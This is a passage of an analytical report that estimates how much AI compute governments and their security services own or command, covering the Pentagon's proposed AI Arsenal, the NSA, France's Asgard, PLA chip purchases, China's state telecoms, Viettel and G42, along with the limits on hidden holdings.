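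We can still estimate a rough upper limit. Flyer and its classified companion, Raven, together reach about 14 petaflops, presumably in 64-bit arithmetic. If El Capitan's AMD chips supplied all of this, the two machines would contain about 230 of them, equivalent to about 230 H100e. The real figure is probably much lower. A typical server core performs around 40 billion 64-bit operations a second, so Flyer's ordinary cores could account for 7 of the 14 petaflops, and Raven's for much of the rest. Some AI chips do very little 64-bit arithmetic and would add little to the petaflops total, but a $20 million budget is too small to buy many of them.

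In July 2026 NVIDIA gave the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, a DGX GB300, a single rack built specifically for AI. It has 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, equivalent to about 180 H100e. *Nvidia donates a DGX GB300 to the US military's top science school* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls it the most powerful supercomputer the Pentagon has. That can't be right for simulation, and it is doubtful even for AI. In 2025 MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre that MIT runs for the Pentagon, announced a machine with more than 600 NVIDIA GPUs and a speed of two "AI exaflops". If that figure assumes sparsity, the machine has about 500 H100e of compute, nearly three times as much as the one in Monterey.

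It is unclear whether the military owns either machine. NVIDIA donated the rack to the Naval Postgraduate School Foundation, a charity that supports the school, so the Navy owns it only if the foundation passed it on. The school will use it for teaching and research such as weather prediction, not for operations. Who owns the machine at Lincoln Laboratory depends on MIT's contract with the government, although the government usually owns equipment that a contractor buys with federal research money.

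The Monterey rack is worth $15 million by one estimate, or about $208,000 per GPU, compared with an estimated cost of $35,000 per GPU for Colossus. The Monterey figure may include the storage and cooling that other companies supplied, or it may be too high.

These machines can't be doing most of the Pentagon's AI work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that GenAI.mil had 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He also said that the military's daily use of AI data had grown eightfold during the war with Iran. A total of 1,000 H100e would provide one for every 1,200 GenAI.mil users, before counting any other work. Commercial clouds probably supply most of the difference, though some may come from clusters that the Pentagon owns and hasn't described.

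Some of the undisclosed hardware is small and close to the fighting. Stanley said his office was installing "edge nodes" with forward units and sending four more tactical data nodes to the Middle East. He didn't give their size. Even a hundred such nodes might be a tiny fraction of the country's AI compute, though they might matter a lot to the units that have them.

### The AI Arsenal request

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, describes its existing GPUs as "scattered clusters". AI Arsenal would replace them with a planned set of data centres. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026), the Pentagon would build several hardened sites at once and install an "initial fleet" of GPUs and AI supercomputers. Each data centre would be a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), built to the security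 standard for handling the most sensitive intelligence.

The $29.5 billion covers buildings and chips, and the request doesn't separate them or give a number of chips. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, which would spend the money, had about $2.1 billion for procurement in fiscal 2026, so AI Arsenal alone would be 14 times that. An increase this large makes delays likely even if Congress provides the full amount.

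It is also unclear how the Pentagon would pay to replace the first chips as they age. The budget includes only about $1.2 billion of planned ordinary procurement for all the office's programmes from 2028 to 2031. Later requests could add more, but for now AI Arsenal looks like a single very large purchase.

Stanley described three sizes of site:

| Type of site | Power | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National compute centres | 100 megawatts or more | Training the largest models on classified data |
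| Regional compute centres | 10 megawatts or more | Adapting models for military commands and intelligence agencies |
| Modular tactical compute | Up to 1 megawatt | Analysing drone footage and intercepted signals in the field, with or without a network |

One national centre could run about 70,000 H100s, assuming every 10,000 need 14 megawatts. That is about 70 times the compute the armed forces have disclosed and more than El Capitan has, so completing a single site would greatly change any count of military compute.

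The national centres also suggest that the Pentagon wants to train models, not only run those that companies supply. Yet Stanley told the same subcommittee that the department should use commercial innovation instead of competing with it. He noted that private companies had spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. The Pentagon could do both by having companies develop the general models and then training them further on secret data, but Stanley doesn't specify in his statement how the work would be divided.

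An official quoted by DefenseScoop said the new infrastructure would support AI throughout the federal government, so civilian agencies might use some of it. Stanley also mentioned joint projects with the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy, so an AI Arsenal site could have several users and perhaps more than one owner.

The Pentagon plans to use companies' existing computing capacity until the first national centres are ready. Stanley presented this as a way to avoid waiting three to five years for new buildings. Much of the compute that officials call AI Arsenal could therefore be rented during that period. Stanley said in May that the department was committing resources to "break ground" on federal land, but he named no site, and his statement is weak evidence that construction had begun.

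### How AI Arsenal relates to "sovereign AI infrastructure"

The budget also contains a $4.2 billion request called "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", and press accounts have left it unclear whether this is part of AI Arsenal. It isn't part of the $29.5 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists both as parts of a larger request for $46 billion, which is also called sovereign AI infrastructure:

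| Part of the request | Who would spend it | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal, procurement | Office of the Secretary of Defense | 29.5 |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure, procurement | Defense Information Systems Agency | 4.2 |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure, operations | Defense Information Systems Agency | 12.3 |
| Total | | 46.0 |

The overview's detailed table assigns the $4.2 billion to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks and many of its ordinary data centres. Defence Blog noted that the budget document it had read didn't name an agency. The budget line had no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026.

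The shared name makes these figures easy to confuse. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, treats the full $46 billion as the AI arsenal. Adding $29.5 billion to $46 billion would count the same money twice, and taking the $4.2 billion line for the whole plan would leave out more than 90% of it.

Part of the $46 billion would go toward hardware that companies own and run. Federal Budget IQ quotes the Pentagon's description of the DISA procurement as a "government-owned and operated AI ecosystem", but the overview of the full request also includes investment in "contractor owned contractor operated capabilities", without giving the amount.

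Procurement money usually buys equipment, whereas operations money usually pays for staff, electricity, repairs and services, including rented computing. On that basis, at most the $33.7 billion in the two procurement lines could plausibly go to government-owned facilities and chips. Even this may be too high, because either line could fund the contractor-owned part.

In November 2025 DISA gave HPE, the company building Mission and Vision, a $931 million agreement to modernise DISA's own data centres, according to the Department of War's *DISA awards $931 million other transaction agreement for data center modernization* (2025). The agreement is for general computing, so it adds nothing to a count of AI chips unless DISA or HPE discloses how many GPUs it includes. It shows that the agency can own a site and still depend on a company to equip it.

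### What Congress had approved by December 2026

Congress normally funds the armed forces through annual spending bills, which need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. The Pentagon instead requested money for AI Arsenal through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by a simple majority. In total, the Pentagon requested $1.1 trillion through the ordinary process and a further $350 billion through reconciliation (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

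The entire sovereign AI request, $29.5 billion for AI Arsenal and $16.5 billion for everything else, was in the reconciliation part rather than the ordinary budget. If the reconciliation bill failed, AI Arsenal would get no money unless Congress moved the funding into another bill.

*The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reported in July that leading Republicans on the spending committees had turned against a third reconciliation bill. House Republicans proposed one that month with $60 billion for defence instead of $350 billion. According to *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026), the House adopted the budget resolution by two votes, but the Senate didn't vote on one before the November elections.

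After the elections, Republicans had until Democrats took control of Congress in January to pass the package. On 12 November Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the full $350 billion immediately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called that amount the minimum, but Rainey (2026) reported in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* that some Pentagon officials were already working with congressional committees on a smaller budget.

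A week later, Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". Senate appropriators had meanwhile put nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into their ordinary Pentagon spending bill, as Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports. Some of this could be for AI Arsenal, which made up about 8% of the original $350 billion, so its proportional share would be nearly $6 billion. But the senators gave priority to missile defence, drones and munitions, so AI Arsenal may well get less or nothing.

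The Senate Armed Services Committee supported the president's ordinary defence request in its version of the annual defence policy bill, but that request included no AI Arsenal money. The policy bill only authorises spending, and a separate law has to provide the funds. In June the White House asked for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, including $67.1 billion for defence. Lackey found no dedicated money for AI software in the emergency request. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and was arguing for software money, so the article contains little about chips.

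As of 3 December, Congress hadn't settled a full-year defence budget, and government funding was due to run out on 11 December. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was preparing a package that would combine a stopgap spending measure with the defence policy bill, but the text wasn't final, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. A stopgap usually continues the previous year's programmes and prevents agencies from starting new ones. AI Arsenal had no funding the previous year, so an ordinary stopgap wouldn't pay for it.

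As of early December 2026, AI Arsenal was only a request, so it adds nothing to the amount of compute the armed forces own. The Pentagon might still find smaller sums in existing budgets, or Congress might fund part of the plan in 2027.

The Pentagon has been leasing land on its bases to private developers, who may build large data centres there before the Pentagon builds its own. Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, describes objections from members of Congress. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that the House defence spending bill requires scrutiny of the proposed sites. As at Argonne, the location of the chips doesn't determine who owns them, and a developer could sell the computing to other customers.

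### What is public about the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, doesn't publish an inventory of its machines. Public information about its computing is a mixture of official facts, press reports and guesses.

The NSA has an officially acknowledged data centre at Camp Williams in Utah, which the Army Corps of Engineers built for more than $1 billion. It opened in the early 2010s, years before large language models created today's demand for AI chips, so we can infer little about its current contents from its original purpose. The NSA could have replaced much of the equipment since then or put its GPUs elsewhere.

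In 2021, HPE announced that the NSA would pay it $2 billion over ten years for high-performance computing, partly for AI. HPE builds and manages the system in a data centre owned by another company, QTS, and provides it as a service. On these terms the NSA rents the capacity, which doesn't count as state-owned unless the contract transfers the hardware to the agency.

The contract is also an imperfect guide to the number of chips. It averages $200 million a year, which has to pay for processors, storage, staff and electricity, and HPE didn't say how much would go to GPUs. HPE signed the ten-year deal before the H100 existed and could have replaced the original hardware by now.

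The journalist James Bamford wrote in *Wired* in 2012 that the NSA was developing a secret code-breaking supercomputer at Oak Ridge, on the same campus as the Department of Energy's open machines. The NSA has not published enough detail for anyone to count its compute, and a code-breaking machine from that period might be of little use for AI.

We infer that the NSA very probably owns some AI chips, because it has to search huge amounts of speech and text in many languages and keeps much of the data on isolated networks. It also wants leading models, as its use of Anthropic's Mythos shows. But we can't tell from this how many chips it owns, since a company could run the searches and the models for it. A few thousand H100e would not be surprising for an agency of its size, and public evidence doesn't rule out tens of thousands.

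Even less is public about the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. Both have bought commercial cloud services. GPUs are well suited to analysing images, but that alone isn't enough to estimate what either agency owns.

### France's classified supercomputer

France has been more open about its main military AI machine than the United States has about most of its own. In October 2024 the defence ministry chose HPE and the French telecoms company Orange to build a classified AI supercomputer at Mont-Valérien, a fortress just west of Paris, for delivery in 2025. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, is in charge of the machine, which is called Asgard. It isn't connected to the internet, and the ministry uses it for secret data that it doesn't want to send to a commercial cloud.

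The ministry called it the most powerful classified supercomputer for AI in Europe. That claim is hard to convert into H100e because nobody publishes a list of Europe's classified machines. If other European armies have only a few hundred GPUs each, a machine with 1,000 could be the most powerful.

France, a medium-sized military power, bought Asgard as a single dedicated machine from established suppliers and planned to have it running in about a year. For AI Arsenal, the Pentagon asked for a network of new sites at a cost that no European defence ministry could match, and eight months later it had no appropriation. France relied on an American builder, so owning Asgard didn't free it from foreign technology.

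### What China's military procurement notices show

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) doesn't announce its AI supercomputers, but its units publish notices of some of their purchases. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have collected these notices. For *Silicon Twist* (2022), Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu examined 24 contracts from 2020 in which PLA units or state-owned defence companies bought AI chips. They could identify 97 individual chips, nearly all designed by American companies, and found no orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei.

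This is a tiny amount of computing power. Even if all 97 chips had been A100s, the leading AI chip of 2020, they would total about 30 H100e. The real total must have been lower, because the contracts also covered weaker chips and chips for embedded equipment.

The United States banned sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022. Reuters reviewed Chinese tender documents in January 2024 and found that military and state bodies were still obtaining NVIDIA chips, mostly in very small batches. One PLA unit in Wuxi had asked for three A100s and, a few months later, one H100. Together, the four chips would provide about 2 H100e of computing power, enough for a small research group but not for training a large model.

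The notices are good evidence that parts of the PLA wanted American chips and could find Chinese dealers to supply them, but very poor evidence of how many chips the PLA owns. Chinese customers had bought about a million H100e through official sales by the end of 2025. If the PLA held 1% of that, it would have 10,000 H100e, more than 300 times the most that the 2020 contracts could contain.

These studies could miss a large purchase. The PLA keeps sensitive contracts secret, and a big cluster for intelligence or weapons work is the sort of purchase it would hide. A notice may describe a "server" or an "intelligent computing platform" without giving the number of chips. A tender also records what a unit wanted, which the supplier may never have delivered.

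The PLA can also get computing without buying chips on the open market. Its National University of Defense Technology designed the Tianhe supercomputers, including one that led the TOP500 from 2013 to 2016 and was housed in a civilian centre in Guangzhou. Military researchers can also use machines owned by state companies or universities. A search for PLA orders of NVIDIA chips would not show any of this computing.

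Later work by CSET covers many more contracts but has the same limitation. A 2025 study of links between China's civilian and military technology sectors used 2,857 AI-related defence contract notices from 2023 and 2024. It shows that suppliers include many private companies and universities as well as the traditional state-owned arms makers. But a contract for image-recognition software or a drone control system doesn't show how many GPUs the buyer has. The number of contracts can rise sharply with little change in the army's stock of AI chips, and a secret order can greatly increase that stock without affecting the count.

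## Which state-owned machines security services command

A government can run whatever it likes on some of the machines it legally owns, but owning others gives it little extra control. Supporters and critics of government-owned chips both tend to assume that ownership brings full control, while people who see the state mainly as a customer think it adds little.

One way to test whether a security service commands a machine is to ask who sets its priorities, who holds the administrator passwords, and who could refuse a job. The US government owns both Frontier, at Oak Ridge, and Venado, at Los Alamos. An intelligence agency that wanted time on Frontier would have to compete with researchers such as astronomers, whereas Venado runs secret work on a network that the public can't reach.

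### Open science laboratories

The government's title to the open laboratories' machines is clear. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, or OLCF, which runs Frontier, told users in a policy guide archived in 2013 that all its computers were US government property. But scientists and laboratory managers decide most of what the machines do. Three programmes divide each year's time on Frontier and on Argonne's Aurora:

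| Programme | Share of time | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | Laboratory managers, after outside scientists rank the proposals |
| ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge | Up to 30% | The Energy Department's Office of Science |
| Director's discretion | Up to 10% | The heads of the two computing centres |

INCITE (2024) sets out this division in its policies, and INCITE (2026) presented the same division to applicants for 2027. According to OLCF (2026), 75 projects shared the 60% in 2026.

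A military laboratory could apply for computing time under OLCF's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026), which invites government laboratories, universities and companies. The programme doesn't favour any nationality or source of funding. But reviewers rank proposals by scientific impact, and only a quarter to a third of new ones succeed. Applications open in April, and the winners start work the following January.

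The awards are also small for an agency with a lot of data to process. INCITE expects to give each project on Frontier between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours, though it can give more. A node-hour is one hour on a unit of four AI chips. Two million node-hours are equivalent to about 170 H100e for a year.

The Energy Department's own share is easier to redirect. One purpose of the department's Leadership Computing Challenge is to respond to national emergencies, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Announces 2022 Leadership Computing Challenge* (2022). In 2020 the programme gave 21 COVID-19 projects 2.3 million node-hours on Summit, Oak Ridge's largest machine at the time. This was more than a third of the time the programme used on Summit that year, based on figures in Parete-Koon (2021). For 2026–27 the programme will get 10% to 30% of each machine, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing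 Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

The emergency time shows that the department can move a substantial part of a supercomputer to urgent work without asking INCITE's reviewers. The army or the NSA would need the department's agreement to do the same, and the laboratory's contractor would still run the machine. OLCF's *Getting Started* limits access to approved projects and their users.

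These rules are mostly department policy, so an energy secretary could rewrite them, and a president could tell the secretary to do it. That is a weakness, but the change would be hard to make quietly because dozens of research teams would lose their computing time.

### Venado and the weapons laboratories

The department did take a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory away from open science. The laboratory installed Venado in 2024 with 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, or about 2,560 H100e. In its first year scientists used it for research on materials, disease treatment and the electricity grid. In January 2025 the laboratory announced that it would move Venado to a classified network, and it had done so by late August. NNSA (2025) said this had always been the plan.

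According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, the move cut off several ongoing research projects, and this is one big reason Los Alamos is getting Mission and Vision. The scientists on those projects had some warning but evidently could not block the move.

Venado is also a rare case of a government machine running a leading company's model out of that company's reach. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed guards, brought a model's weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.) The model was o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). OpenAI would work with Microsoft under the agreement, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*.

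Venado has no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI has no obvious way to switch off or change its model there. But as with Claude, the developer still controls newer versions, and training can make the model refuse. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the armed forces wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

It is less clear whether a security service commands Venado. The NNSA sets its priorities, and researchers at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, share it to study problems such as how plutonium ages. The NNSA is a civilian agency outside the armed forces and intelligence services. Congress chose this separation in 1946, when it gave nuclear weapons work to a civilian commission instead of the army. The armed forces can say which warheads they need, but they can't simply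 order that Venado be used to search intercepted phone calls.

The separation may matter little in practice. The weapons laboratories design warheads for the armed forces and do paid work for intelligence agencies. A president who wanted to use Venado for surveillance would face fewer obstacles than at Oak Ridge, because no panel of outside scientists would have to agree and few people would find out. Security services command almost none of Venado or El Capitan under a strict definition of the term, but nearly all of both machines if the definition includes the NNSA.

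### China's state-owned telecoms companies

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom may together own more AI compute than all the large public research machines in the United States provide. They report their compute in exaflops (EFLOPS). China Mobile's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic (FP16). The other two companies' figures probably are too, though their results don't state the precision.

One H100 reaches 0.99 petaflops in dense 16-bit arithmetic, half its 8-bit speed. If the companies' chips also run twice as fast in 8-bit, one exaflop of 16-bit capacity is about 1,000 H100e. If they run no faster in 8-bit, or if the companies' figures include the speedup from sparsity, one exaflop is about 500 H100e.

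| Company | End of 2025, exaflops | June 2026, exaflops | June 2026, H100e | Includes rented capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 92.5 | 112.7 | 57,000 to 114,000 | Yes |
| China Telecom | 46 | 70.8 | 36,000 to 72,000 | No |
| China Unicom | 45 | Just over 45 | 23,000 to 45,000 | Not stated |

The latest figures come from China Mobile's *Interim Report 2026* (2026), China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) and China Unicom's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026). The 2025 figures for China Mobile and China Unicom come from the companies' filings, and those for China Telecom come from Caixin Global's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026).

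The state-owned total is somewhat lower than the table suggests, because the table includes capacity that China Mobile rents but doesn't report separately. China Telecom does report how much it owns, which is 70.8 exaflops. More than 118.8 are available through Xirang, its platform for assigning jobs to machines, but the other 48 belong to partners, so using the larger number would overstate China Telecom's holdings by two-thirds. An older count of partner capacity, in TelecomLead's *China Telecom reveals AI deployment strategy during first-half*, was 22 exaflops from 39 partners.

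China Unicom's figure is the least informative. It barely changed in the first half of 2026, although the company invested over 80% more in computing than a year earlier. The new equipment may not have been running yet, or the company may not have updated its count.

At the end of 2025 the three companies had between 93,000 and 185,000 H100e. That is 9% to 19% of the roughly one million that Chinese customers had bought through official sales, and a smaller share if smuggled chips are included.

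There are some good reasons to think China's security services could command these machines. A state-owned parent company holds 68.67% of China Mobile's shares, and the Communist Party chooses the heads of all three groups. China Unicom calls itself part of a "national team". A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support intelligence work.

The companies also have the technical means to redirect a lot of computing at once. China Telecom's Xirang system can assign work to more than 20 kinds of chip, and the company wants to use it to see, use and control computing throughout its network. China Mobile and China Unicom have similar systems. A few managers could therefore move jobs across the country remotely. Yicai Global's *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* reports that China Mobile's installations range from 100 AI cards to more than 10,000. The small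 ones would be of little use for training a leading model, but they could analyse messages or video.

A civilian commission, not the army or the Ministry of State Security, supervises the state's shares in the three groups. The army has had to stay out of most commercial business since 1998, when China's leaders ordered it to give up its companies. To use the groups' machines, the army or the ministry would have to persuade the managers or get the party's leaders to overrule them. That requirement would hinder a single service acting alone, but it is weak protection against the leaders themselves.

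The intelligence law is also a poor reason to count state-owned companies in particular, because it applies to Alibaba and Tencent too. The Pentagon has listed all three groups as Chinese military companies, but the American law behind the list covers firms that contribute to China's defence industry as well as those its army controls.

Most of the machines are also in use for other work. China Telecom reports using 94% of its AI capacity, and China Mobile reports using more than 90% of the capacity it has in service. Some customers are state bodies. China Telecom's Security Smart Eye, for instance, covers more than 20,000 "governance institutions". But a police force that buys video analysis from a telecoms company doesn't decide what the rest of the machine runs. Some capacity may be reserved for the army or the police, but the companies don't identify any in their results.

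### Viettel and its owner, the defence ministry

Vietnam's Ministry of National Defence owns all of Viettel, and army officers run the company. Its products include radars and other military equipment. The ministry can set Viettel's priorities, and there are no outside shareholders to object. Viettel's own staff hold the passwords to its machines.

Viettel publicises the electrical power of its data centres more than their AI capacity. The one it opened at Hoa Lac, near Hanoi, in 2024 has 30 megawatts, enough for about 21,000 H100s if every server there were an AI server. The real number must be much lower, because the centre also hosts ordinary websites, storage and business software. In 2025 Viettel began work on a centre in Ho Chi Minh City with a planned 140 megawatts, but that figure doesn't show how many AI chips it will have either.

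Viettel makes most of its money from civilians, and the ministry would damage its own business if it kept interrupting paying customers. The army therefore probably directs only a small part of Viettel's computing on an ordinary day. But security-service command depends on what the army could direct, and it could take over far more without anyone else's consent. Viettel's chips are thus much closer to an army's own machines than China Mobile's are, even if both companies usually serve the same kinds of customer.

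### G42 and command through one person

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the president of the United Arab Emirates, is both the country's national security adviser and the chairman of G42, its leading AI company. If he wanted G42's machines for a security task, he would consider his own request as the company's chairman.

This link may give the security services more influence over G42 than China's security services have over China Mobile, but it is less durable than Viettel's link to its ministry. The president could end it by giving either job to somebody else. An adviser also doesn't necessarily command every security service.

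It isn't clear whether G42 is state-owned. Mubadala, a state investment fund, is a shareholder, but so are private investors, including Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and got a seat on the board. Sheikh Tahnoon's own business interests are also involved. G42's compute belongs in a count of state-owned compute only if the government controls the company. Someone who counts a ruling family's holdings as the state's would include it, but someone who requires a majority government shareholding might not.

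Americans could also refuse a security service's request to use the machines. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, or about 88,000 H100e, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The US government could withhold later chips if G42 broke those requirements. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate it. If they do, American companies will control access to some of the largest machines in the UAE.

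### Capacity that services use but don't own

American security services also use a lot of computing that belongs to companies. According to Federal News Network, the eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to supply the Pentagon's classified networks will work at security Impact Level 6, for data up to secret, and Impact Level 7, for highly restricted data. The Pentagon didn't explain how it would use the new tools.

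*AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports that in June Amazon's cloud business, AWS, launched a service for companies' classified work and offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. If renting an H100 costs $20,000 a year, $1 billion would rent 50,000 of them for a year, slightly more than El Capitan's entire capacity. The agencies could also spend the credits on storage and ordinary processors, so this is an upper limit on the AI compute involved.

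CoreWeave has a similar plan with Leidos, a large defence contractor. CoreWeave would offer its AI cloud inside data centres that meet the SCIF standard, and Leidos would help with security approval and connect the cloud to the agencies' systems. The customers would be the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, according to Constantin (2026), *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*. Constantin thinks the difficulty is getting clearance, not chips. If so, CoreWeave could add classified capacity quickly once its sites are approved, perhaps faster than the Pentagon could build its own. The companies announced the plan in July but didn't say how many chips it would involve.

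An intelligence agency can probably use a classified cloud much more freely than it can use Frontier, even though the government owns Frontier. The agency submits jobs without scientific review, and the cloud company's cleared staff keep the machines running. But Amazon or CoreWeave owns the chips, so this capacity doesn't belong in the state-owned total unless a contract transfers the hardware to the government. Leaving it out understates what American security services can use in normal times, perhaps by a lot.

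The Army's plans for data centres on its bases are easier to mistake for government ownership. In March 2026 it conditionally chose two companies to build them:

| Base | Company | Land | Planned first operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle, an investment firm | 1,384 acres | Fiscal 2027 |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | CyrusOne, a data centre operator | 1,201 acres | Fiscal 2029 |

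The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) says the companies will finance, build, operate and eventually dismantle the sites. The announcement began exclusive negotiations but didn't complete the deals. Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that the leases are to run for 50 years and that each project is likely to cost its company billions of dollars.

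The Army would own the land and could control access to it, but that wouldn't let it choose what the computers do. The data centre's owner might not be able to either, because operators such as CyrusOne often rent space to tenants who bring their own chips. The Army could therefore own the land, CyrusOne the building and a cloud company the machines. The Army says the projects will give its forces more computing power, and the final leases may reserve some capacity for them. The reserved chips would still belong to someone else, so it would be a seizure if the Army used its control of the base to take them over.

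### A weight for each type of machine

The weights below are rough judgements of the share of each type of compute that a security service could direct without an outsider's consent. For example, an army with a weight of 0.8 could direct 80% of the compute it owns. The low weights are based on a strict definition of "security services" and the assumption that formal rules would constrain them. The high weights are based on a broader definition that includes the NNSA and the assumption that an agency could get past many of the rules.

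| Type of machine | Low | High | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies' own machines | 0.9 | 1 | The agency sets priorities and can replace a contractor that refuses. A little time may go to other users. |
| Armed forces' own machines, such as France's Asgard | 0.8 | 1 | Commanders decide, but research centres may promise some time to outside scientists. |
| US weapons laboratories, such as Venado and El Capitan | 0.1 | 0.9 | No outside committee could refuse, but the NNSA is a civilian agency. The low weight allows for work done for intelligence agencies. |
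| Open science and university machines, such as Frontier and Aurora | 0 | 0.1 | Scientists and civilian officials allocate the time. The high weight allows for emergency use. |
| China's state-owned telecoms companies | 0 | 0.3 | Managers and party leaders stand between the services and the machines. Some capacity may be reserved for the army or police. |
| Viettel | 0.5 | 1 | The defence ministry owns and directs it, but most customers are civilians. |
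| G42, if it counts as state-owned | 0.1 | 0.6 | The national security adviser is chairman, but American partners and export licences limit what he can order. |
| Company clouds on classified networks, including CoreWeave's plan | 0 | 0 | Companies own the chips, so the capacity is outside the state-owned total. |
| Private data centres on Army land | 0 | 0 | The Army would own only the land. |

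## How much could be hidden, and what limits it

The machines that security services control most fully are also the hardest to count. But AI chips need electricity, money, a supplier and a building, and outsiders can use each of these to estimate an upper limit on how many could be hidden. Within these limits, the United States could have a secret stock several times the size of El Capitan, but probably not one that rivals a hyperscaler's. The limits rule out much less in China.

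### How holdings stay out of sight

The United States publishes only two totals for intelligence spending each year, one for national agencies such as the NSA and the CIA ($76.5 billion in fiscal 2024) and one for military intelligence ($29.8 billion). The government doesn't break down either total by agency, so a billion-dollar order of GPUs wouldn't show up in either. The Pentagon's published procurement budget also has lines described only as "classified programs".

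Lists of government data centres have a similar gap. The Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act of 2014 required large federal agencies to submit an inventory of their data centres every year. The defense secretary and the director of national intelligence could waive this requirement for national security systems, which include systems for intelligence, code-breaking and military command. They had to explain a waiver to congressional committees within 30 days, so a few members of Congress may know about sites that are missing from the inventory. Even a complete inventory would be a poor guide to AI compute, because Congress mainly wanted to find surplus data centres to close.

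Buying through contractors hides the final owner from anyone tracking chip sales. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA often sells through server manufacturers and other distributors, so an intelligence agency's order may look like a sale to HPE or Dell. The agency doesn't need to deceive anyone, since many ordinary customers buy servers the same way.

Some lists include a machine but not its owner's name. China's own ranking of its 100 fastest supercomputers gives the owner of one large machine only as "Server Provider", according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*. The 100 machines had a combined speed of 1.406 exaflops, less than El Capitan alone. The total had grown by only 0.6% in a year, which is hard to believe unless owners were leaving out their new machines.

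### What the TOP500 leaves out

The TOP500 sorts supercomputers into six sectors, including "classified", according to WikiChip Fuse's *TOP500 50th List Anniversary*. The label is little help in finding secret machines, because an owner who wants to hide a machine won't submit it to the list. None of the 20 fastest machines in the June 2026 data from Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) has that label. El Capitan is listed under "research", although it mostly runs secret nuclear weapons simulations. A machine in Buffalo, New York, owned by G42's cloud company, Core42, is listed under "others".

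Absence from the list isn't a sign of secrecy either. The Next Platform (2025) points out that a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois doesn't submit its machines, and most big cloud companies don't take part.

China's absence was more deliberate. It had 228 machines on the TOP500 list in November 2019. By November 2026 it had 18, compared with 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Chinese submissions ended in 2023, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), but Chinese institutions had already been holding back their fastest machines.

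Chinese and American sources have both linked the halt in China's TOP500 submissions to tensions with the United States. An anonymous Chinese scientist quoted in South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* blamed worsening relations between the two countries and said that submissions had "halted indefinitely". Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who co-founded the TOP500, speculated to Ling in *US guru says China’s supercomputer power may exceed all countries* that holding first place might provoke Washington into restricting more technology. Asia Financial reports that Dongarra later told the Wall Street Journal that China had machines faster than the American leaders but hadn't submitted the results. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded to the Journal's article with an editorial, *Supercomputing becoming a 'covert war?'*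 (2024), that blamed American measures for the secrecy. None of this is official policy, but the explanation is plausible because the United States had put Chinese supercomputing centres on its export blacklist in 2015 and 2021, and several developers of Chinese supercomputers in 2019.

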